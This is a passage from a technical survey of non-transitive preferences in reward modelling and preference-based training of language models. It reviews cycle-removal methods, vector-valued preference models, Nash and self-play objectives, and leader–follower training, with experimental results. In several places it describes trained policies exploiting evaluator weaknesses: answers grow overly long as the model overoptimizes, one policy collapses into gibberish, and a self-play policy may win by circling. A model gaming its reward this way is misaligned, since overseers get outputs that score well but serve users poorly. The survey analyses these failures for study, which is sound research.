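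### Training against a bettor

Andrews and Sarkar suggested using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training signal. Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, but trained language models to state coherent probabilities, not to judge responses. If a model assigns probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the added loss is |p + q − 1|/2, which is 0.1 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. Another term penalizes the model for answering the same question differently in two formats.

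Ordinary training makes no such comparison. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from people who believe a claim and half from people who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the believers' style. Dragonevskiy argues that more data can't remove this inconsistency, because predicting the text accurately requires it. Similarly, the usual loss for a reward model never compares two wordings of the same answer.

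The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with the new penalty. The typical profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone. But in two runs, the model's probabilities no longer reflected the truth. Some settled at 50%, while others became extreme and consistent but unrelated to the facts.

A later experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the typical profit fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the coherence penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on facts still collapsed in one run in four. An evaluator trained with a coherence penalty would therefore also need reliable labels, and even those might not be enough.

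Dragonevskiy also tried making probabilities coherent after the fact, without training. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on statements and their negations but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases, possibly because making two estimates agree can move the better one towards the worse one.

### Deleting the comparisons that close a cycle

Developers can also leave a judge as it is and clean its verdicts before turning them into rewards. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Cycle Incidence Rate, call their version Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). Suppose a policy writes four responses, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. The method takes four steps:

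1. It draws an arrow from the better response to the worse one in each pair, which gives six arrows here.
2. It puts the responses in order. A response with no losses goes to the front and one with no wins to the back, so D goes last. From the rest, it picks the response with the most wins minus losses. A, B and C each have one win and one loss, so it has to break a tie. If it picks A, then B has no remaining losses and comes next, which gives the order A, B, C, D.
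3. It deletes every arrow that points backward in this order. Only the arrow from C to A does.
4. It gives each response a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

| Response | Wins minus losses before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | −3 | −3 |

Before the cleaning, A, B and C had equal rewards. Afterward, training favors A, although the judge preferred C to A. If the method had picked B in step 2, B would have had the highest reward. With four responses and no tied verdicts, any cycle leads to an arbitrary choice like this. If the method chooses at random each time, the undeserved gains should roughly cancel out over many prompts.

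Larger groups give cycle removal more evidence of a mistake, because one wrong verdict can conflict with many correct ones. Suppose ten responses have a true order, and the judge wrongly prefers the worst to the best. Each of the eight responses in between forms a cycle with that mistake if the judge compares it correctly with both. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, there will be about 6.5 such cycles on average (8 × 0.9²). But if the judge's only mistake is to swap two neighbors in the order, cycle removal can't detect it, because the verdicts contain no cycle. Swaps like this are probably the most common mistakes, since neighbors are close calls.

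### Whether cleaned verdicts train better policies

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several kinds of reward, using 1,000 user prompts and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding requests, with the standard deviation across five runs of each method.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| A separate score for each response | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
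| Raw win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Win rates after random deletions | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Most of the improvement over scoring responses separately came from comparing them with each other. TCR improved on raw win rates by another 1.3 points. With five runs each, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The evidence that TCR beats Elo ratings, which are calculated from each response's wins and losses as in chess, is even weaker.

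Comparing HodgeRank with win-rate rewards gives another rough estimate of the noise in the scores. HodgeRank takes its rewards from the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition. If a judge compares every pair and declares no ties, these rewards are the win rates on a different scale, and GRPO's normalization removes the difference. The two methods should therefore train nearly the same policy, yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Much of that gap is probably due to chance, though ties might explain some of it.

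Other results make a small benefit more likely. TCR beat raw win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four sets of instructions for the judge, and the smallest gain came with the instructions that produced the fewest cycles. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, graded out of 10, TCR scored 8.06 and raw win rates scored 7.58, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. Separate scores also did well, at 7.93.

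TCR leaves the rewards unchanged when there is no cycle. With these instructions, the judge produced cycles on only 6.7% of prompts in a test with four responses per prompt, so a large gain would have been surprising. Deleting mistaken verdicts also makes the rewards more accurate, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that the cycles themselves caused the harm.

### What a deletion can lose

TCR treats cycles as random errors, and the main objection to removing them is that they may reflect real disagreement among annotators. If C over A was a mistake, deleting it improves the reward. But if the judge accurately predicts the three groups of annotators, two thirds of whom prefer C to A, deleting it leaves the order A, B, C, which only one group holds. The deleted comparison is the only one on which both other groups disagree with that order.

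Deleting a comparison can also remove the only evidence of a less common concern. In the kettle example, the reader chose detail over brevity only once, and that choice showed that an answer can be too short. Deleting it produces a consistent ranking with the shortest answer first, and a policy trained on that ranking would learn that shorter is always better.

Asking the judge again wouldn't show which kind of cycle it was, because the judge repeats many of its mistakes. Developers would need to ask people about the disputed pair, ideally people from different groups.

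### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea one stage earlier. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models in both orders, and used its verdicts to train a smaller judge. They ranked the answers in each cycle by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. Some of the dropped verdicts had changed with the order of the answers, so the filter removed some position bias as well as cycles.

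Training on the cleaned data reduced the judge's rate of non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, while dropping a random 20% of the data made little difference. These rates are not directly comparable to the single-digit cycle rates reported elsewhere, because they measure the share of answers in sets of seven that belong to some cycle, including cycles that contain ties. If a judge ranked seven answers perfectly except for preferring the worst to the best, the rate would be 100%, because all seven would belong to a cycle.

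Agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, despite the large gain in consistency. Yu and colleagues also note that human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time in this kind of evaluation, and that the questions may have no generally accepted ranking of answers. If so, some of the verdicts they removed as poor data may have reflected real disagreement. They did not test policies trained on the judges.

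### Merging several judges

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, added up several judges' preferences for each pair of responses. They then deleted the comparisons that closed a cycle, trying to remove as little total weight as possible, and ranked the responses by the comparisons that remained.

In one trial, three small judges chose among ten responses from Qwen2-72B, and five benchmarks measured the quality of the chosen response. The best single judge had an average score of 52.73. Merging the three judges' preferences raised the average to 54.87, and removing cycles as well raised it to 56.05, so merging contributed more than cycle removal. When the larger Qwen2-72B was the only judge, removing cycles raised the score from 53.07 to 55.02.

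Hu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true preferences with high probability when there are enough judges. The proof assumes that a consistent order exists and that each judge errs independently and less than half the time. Both assumptions can fail. Judges trained on similar data may share a preference for long answers, and merging their judgments would only make that preference look better supported. Merging can also create a Condorcet cycle even if every judge is consistent, as it does for the three groups of annotators.

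The researchers also fine-tuned two older models on responses selected by the method and scored the results with a reward model. Llama-2-7B averaged 67.17, compared with 66.65 when trained on the longest responses. Mistral-7B averaged 63.50, compared with 62.52. They didn't report fine-tuning on responses selected without cycle removal, so these small gains could come entirely from using several judges.

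### Curating millions of comparisons

Developers may do better by finding bad labels whether or not they form cycles. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained scalar reward models on 26 million of them.

They began with about a million comparisons. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on comparisons that people had checked. They then found unchecked comparisons similar to the ones it handled badly, and had language models label these using human-labeled examples as a guide. They found up to eight similar comparisons for each one the reward model got wrong, but only two for one it got right with 80% confidence.

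For the remaining millions, they kept a label without further checks if the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough that the label was right. Another reward model, trained only on comparisons that people had verified, also helped to select the data. This process can catch cycles even though it doesn't test for them. A scalar reward model's scores can't match every comparison in a cycle, so at least one comparison goes on to further checks. But most preference datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so most of the bad labels this process finds are probably unrelated to cycles.

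The resulting reward models were much more accurate. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The gains for a policy were smaller in the TCR experiments, which used another Skywork-Reward-V2 model as a baseline. Training Qwen3-8B on that model's scores raised its Arena-Hard result from 49.2 to 50.0. Training it on cleaned verdicts from the 32-billion-parameter judge raised the result to 52.5, although that judge was four times as large as the Skywork model.

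Keeping the labels that match a reward model's predictions can reinforce its mistakes. If the model overrates long answers, it will assign high confidence to labels that favor them. The human-checked comparisons protect against this, but only for the kinds of mistake they reveal.

### Teaching annotators to fit the model

Developers can try to change how people choose instead of cleaning labels afterward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes in a driving game. Players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin, and gain 50 for reaching the goal.

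People may compare such routes by adding up the points so far or by looking ahead to the total each route can still reach. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One route goes three moves away from it and picks up a coin, for a total of −2, while another goes three moves towards it, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first route, but someone who looks ahead prefers the second, because it can still finish with 44 points and the first with only 39. Always using the same method rules out cycles, because each method gives every route a number, but switching between them can create cycles. Even consistent choices can mislead a learning algorithm that assumes people add up the points when they are looking ahead.

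Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's choices into line with the algorithm's assumption. Showing people the relevant calculation worked well, but developers can't do this in practice because they would need to know the true reward already. Training people to use one of two methods also worked, whichever method they learned. In a new task, however, people trained in one of the methods didn't follow it at all, which the researchers suggest may have been due to fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question was the easiest option but had clear effects only for some methods in some settings.

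These experiments didn't involve language. When annotators compare single responses, adding up the points and looking ahead give much the same result, so the researchers expect the approach to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks. The approach also depends on developers choosing a good rule. If they taught annotators always to pick the shorter of two correct answers, the labels for the kettle question would be perfectly consistent, but they would no longer show that a one-line answer can leave out something the user needs.

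## Trials of methods that keep cyclic preferences

Cycles can reflect real disagreement, so some researchers try to keep them. This requires an evaluator that can represent a cycle and a training goal that still makes sense when every response loses to some other response.

### Encoding a cycle with vectors

A pairwise judge that reads two responses together can already represent cycles, but it has to read every pair, and its verdict may depend on their order. The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It reads each response once, as a scalar reward model does, but outputs a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. In the smallest version, A gets the vector (a₁, a₂), B gets (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of preferring A to B are

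a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

This product is antisymmetric, which means that swapping the responses flips its sign, so their order can't affect the verdict.

Suppose the vectors are (0, 1) for A, (0.87, −0.5) for B and (−0.87, −0.5) for C. These are the twelve, four and eight o'clock positions from the earlier description of Formenti and colleagues' preference models, which use the same design. The log-odds are:

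A over B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87

C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next with 70% probability. The model also learns a scale for each prompt, and a scale of 0.8 would reproduce the 67% majorities of the three equal groups of annotators. A Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the first number is 1 for every response, so the formula becomes a₂ − b₂, a difference between two scores.

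Longer vectors work the same way, except that each pair of numbers gives one product and the products are added. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2K numbers can reproduce any set of log-odds among K responses. Their trained models used vectors of two to eight numbers.

GPM was tested on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each cycle had three responses, and the criterion that decided the winner changed from pair to pair. For example, A could beat B on honesty, B could beat C on helpfulness, and C could beat A on truthfulness. On four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%.

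A ranking of three responses can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the best possible score for a Bradley-Terry model was about 67%. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but three of the four models came close to that maximum. The experiment shows that GPM can learn a cycle when the labels contain one, but not that people have such preferences, since the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

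GPM also scored higher than Bradley-Terry models on ordinary comparisons. On RewardBench, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for models built on Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% for models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the larger gain probably came from a weak baseline. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining both kinds of model on Gemma-2B, with scores of 79.8% for the Bradley-Terry model and 81.0% for the best GPM. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model can represent cycles, because each example has a correct answer.

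Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. They used SPPO, which rewards a response for its win rate against the policy's other responses, and their own variant, GPO, which uses the average log-odds of winning instead. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the last round. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.

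| Evaluator size and method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Tokens, Bradley-Terry | Tokens, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 1,969 | 3,249 |

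The policies trained on GPM won more often, but they wrote longer answers and did worse after the correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognizing the value of comprehensive answers. The last row doesn't fit that explanation well and looks more like overoptimization. That policy's answers grew to 3,249 tokens, while its MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 before training to 7.54. Its Bradley-Terry counterpart scored 8.26.

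### Separating the ranking from the cycle

GPM has to represent both general quality and cycles in the same vectors, and it sometimes can't with only two numbers per response. Those numbers place each response on a circle, where it beats only the responses less than half a turn clockwise from it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a fourth response, D, beats them all. The cycle spreads A, B and C around the circle, for example at twelve, four and eight o'clock. No half of the circle contains all three, so D can't beat them all.

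Huang and colleagues solve this with the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, which adds an ordinary reward to the vectors:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (vector product of A and B)

Suppose D has a reward of 2 and the same vector as A, while A, B and C each have a reward of 0. With a scale of 0.8, D beats A 88% of the time, B 94% and C 79%, and A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle.

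Longer GPM vectors can also represent D. Huang and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because, for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle for which the vectors can't also represent a response that beats all its members. But their proof considers only one way of encoding that cycle, and elsewhere in the proof they encode an equivalent cycle and a dominant response using four numbers per response. A stronger argument for HRC is that it may learn such preferences more easily. On constructed data with a cycle and a dominant response, HRC found the dominant response sooner than a four-number GPM did and reached higher final accuracy.

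HRC resembles the Hodge decomposition, but training doesn't guarantee that it fully separates the ranking from the cycles. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part also contained some of the ranking. Its size therefore isn't a reliable measure of how cyclic the annotators' preferences are.

On RewardBench 2, the best HRC model scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, compared with 56.4% for the best GPM and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues emphasize the improvement on questions with several correct answers, but the percentages imply 102 such questions, so the Llama model's lead there is one question. Small design choices mattered about as much as the overall gain. Removing the limit on vector length from a larger Llama version,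 for example, raised its score by 0.6 points.

They also trained policies for three rounds with SPPO, and with a variant called DSPPO that changes the weights of HRC's two parts as training proceeds. These are the final scores:

| Evaluator and method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, Gemma evaluator | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, Llama evaluator | Arena-Hard, Gemma evaluator | Arena-Hard, Llama evaluator |
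|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The best results came from DSPPO, which gives the cyclic part less weight than the ranking part. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the length-controlled win rate with the Llama evaluator from 41.9% to 38.7%. In these experiments, most of the useful signal seems to have been in the ranking part.

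### A policy that no other policy beats

When every response loses to another, even a better evaluator leaves open what the policy should write. One answer is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. If one response beats every other, however narrowly, the Nash policy always writes it, and otherwise it has to choose at random among several.

For the three equal groups, the Nash policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each. Its wins and losses against each response cancel out, so it wins exactly half the time against any mixture of the three. An uneven mix can be beaten; for example, a policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each loses 54% of the time to one that always writes C.

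This goal is less sensitive to small changes in the population than a scalar reward. In the earlier example with groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, moving one annotator in a hundred to the second group changed which response had the highest reward. The same move changes the Nash policy's probabilities for A, B and C only from 34%, 32% and 34% to 34%, 34% and 32%.

But a Nash policy may often write a response that many people dislike. Suppose 45% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B. Then 80% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The Nash policy writes A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. B is rare because A beats it easily, and C does well when B is rare because C beats A. Yet A has the highest average win rate and is the first or second choice of 80% of annotators, while C is the last choice of 45%. The Nash guarantee covers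 only contests between policies. Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee for users' average utility than RLHF, but that doesn't make it better for every population.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposed this goal for language models in 2023. In its main algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. The paper proves that the latest policy, not just an average over rounds, converges to the Nash policy of the game with a KL penalty. It also tests the method on text summarization, using a judge that compares summaries in pairs.

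### One policy playing against itself

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a Nash policy can be found by training one policy instead of two competing ones. The game treats both sides alike, so two copies that start identical and learn in the same way stay identical. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), samples several attempts from one policy and rewards each by its win rate against the others. With suitable updates, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a Nash policy, and it does so faster if one option clearly beats the rest.

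Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated choices and control tasks, not language models. They first combined, in varying proportions, three groups that ranked three options differently. SPO found the Nash mix almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model typically converged to a single option, even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons.

A simulated four-legged robot had to choose where to walk on a flat surface. The researchers divided the surface into slices around a central point and compared where the robot stood at the end of each attempt. A position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so the preferences formed a cycle around the center. Within a slice, positions near the outer edge beat positions near the center. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving around a circle with a radius of about 10.

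This policy followed a preference cycle over the course of training, not within a single attempt. Swamy and colleagues count it as a success because the positions covered the circle evenly on average. But if training stopped at a particular moment, the robot would favor whichever direction it had reached. The reward may also have encouraged the circling. To save computation, SPO compares each attempt with a stored set of recent ones, so a robot that stays slightly ahead of its recent positions can win more than half of these comparisons.

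SPO was less reliable with noisy feedback. When the researchers randomly flipped some preferences, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

### Making the final policy settle

A simple self-play update shows why the policy can circle. It multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and the policy writes A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. The win rates of A, B and C against this mix are 50%, 46% and 54%. If η is 5, the update changes their probabilities to about 49%, 20% and 30%.

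To reach the even mix, the policy would have to produce B more often, but B becomes rarer because it keeps losing to the common response A. The policy ends up slightly farther from the even mix than it started, and with repeated updates it circles the mix and drifts outward.

Updates that look ahead can correct the drift. An extragradient update takes a trial step, recalculates the win rates there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. In the example, this gives 46%, 22% and 32%, closer to the even mix than the starting policy. Pásztor and colleagues cite EGPO, a 2025 method of this kind, for its strong guarantees about the final policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest optimistic mirror descent, which uses the latest change in win rates to anticipate the next round. A strong enough KL penalty towards a fixed reference model also corrects the drift, as Chen and colleagues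 proved for IPO.

The proofs for GPO and DSPPO cover only the average of the policies from all rounds, but the benchmark results come from the policy after a single round. Three rounds may be too few to show whether the policies cycle.

### Letting a second policy revise the answer

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous contest with one in which the players take turns. As in the search for disagreement described earlier, a Leader writes a response and a Follower reads it and writes an alternative, but here training rewards the player whose response the judge prefers. Without a KL penalty, this game always has a solution without randomness.

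In the example with groups of 45%, 20% and 35%, the Follower can beat A 55% of the time by writing C, B 80% of the time by writing A, and C 65% of the time by writing B. The Leader therefore does best by writing A, which also has the highest average win rate. If the Follower revises its own answers, it moves from A to C to B and back to A.

This is the same path as in the revision loop, but the Follower receives only one reward for each revision of the Leader's answer, so it can't accumulate reward by cycling through the answers. Pásztor and colleagues regard the path as useful because each of the three answers is some group's favorite, so a user who sees all three can choose. With three equal groups, a Nash policy would need 5.5 random answers on average to produce all three.

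The Follower's task is also more stable than self-play, because the best reply to A is C however often the Leader writes A. Formenti and colleagues prove that both final policies in a game of this kind converge to its solution if each has a KL penalty and the Follower learns faster. The policies' error is at most a fixed multiple of a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes a finite set of responses and exact calculations, and large language models don't satisfy these assumptions.

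Pásztor and colleagues trained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The Follower consistently beat policies trained with RLHF or Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower could also improve answers from other model families without further training.

These results are promising, but a win rate can exaggerate how much a revision improves an answer. In a symmetric cycle, the model that answers second can win 2/3 of the time, although no answer is better overall. To check for this, researchers could compare the Follower's answers with answers the Follower hadn't seen, or have it revise several times and compare the last version with the first.

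In a small separate test, Formenti and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method and had a language model judge the answers to 500 prompts. The Stackelberg Leader beat the Nash policy 54.9% of the time. But a Leader trained only to avoid disagreement among preference models, with no reward for being preferred, beat the Nash policy at the same rate and was about even with the Stackelberg Leader. The test didn't include the original model, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improved on it.

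### What it costs to keep a cycle

Pásztor and colleagues argue that the randomness of Nash policies is a drawback where users need consistent and reliable answers. For example, someone who asks the same medical question twice could get different advice. On matters of taste, however, a random choice gives every group its favorite some of the time, while a fixed answer always disappoints the same people.

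Comparing responses also takes more computation than scoring them. SPO's stored set of past attempts doesn't work for language models, because answers to one prompt can't be compared with answers to another, so the policy has to write at least two answers to each prompt. With eight answers, a judge that reads pairs needs 28 readings, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders, while GPM and HRC need eight.

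A less obvious cost is the number of labels. Formenti and colleagues' argument that flexible preference models may have larger errors to exploit rests on an example with K responses to one prompt and n annotations for every pair. The example assumes that there are no true cycles, because the probability of preferring response i to response j is exactly

1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ

where rᵢ is the reward of response i. They compare two ways of estimating these probabilities:

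- The preference estimator treats each pair separately. Its estimate is the share of the n annotators who preferred i to j.
- The reward estimator first estimates each response's reward from all its comparisons. It adds up (share preferring i to j − 1/2) over every other response j and divides by K. It then puts these rewards into the formula above, limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten responses are equally good and each pair has ten annotations. The preference estimator's typical error (its standard deviation) is about 16 percentage points, because each estimate relies on only ten labels. The reward estimator's is about 7 points, because it also uses how the pair's two responses did against the other eight. With K equally good responses, the preference estimator's typical error is √(K/2) times the reward estimator's. Formenti and colleagues compare upper limits on the errors,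 but the typical errors differ too.

When preferences are truly cyclic, the preference estimator can be more accurate than the reward estimator. With the three equal groups, the reward estimator gives every pair a probability close to 50% however many labels it has, so its error never falls much below 17 points. The preference estimator's typical error drops below that level once each pair has more than eight labels. Whether to keep cycles therefore depends on their strength and the amount of data available.

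GPM falls between a scalar reward and separate estimates of every pair in how many independent numbers it has to estimate. For ten responses, a scalar reward has nine, a GPM with two numbers per response has up to 17, a GPM with four has up to 30, and separate estimates of every pair have 45. Using fewer numbers per response should therefore leave less noise for a policy to exploit, but the GPM can then represent fewer kinds of cycle.

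The policy experiments don't settle whether this makes flexible evaluators easier to exploit in practice. The very long answers from Zhang and colleagues' policy fit the argument, but in *Writing-Zero* the policy that collapsed into gibberish was trained on a scalar reward model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on GPM wrote only slightly longer answers than those trained on Bradley-Terry models. The averages were 2,168 tokens compared with 2,049 for the Gemma evaluators, and 2,210 compared with 2,165 for the Llama ones.
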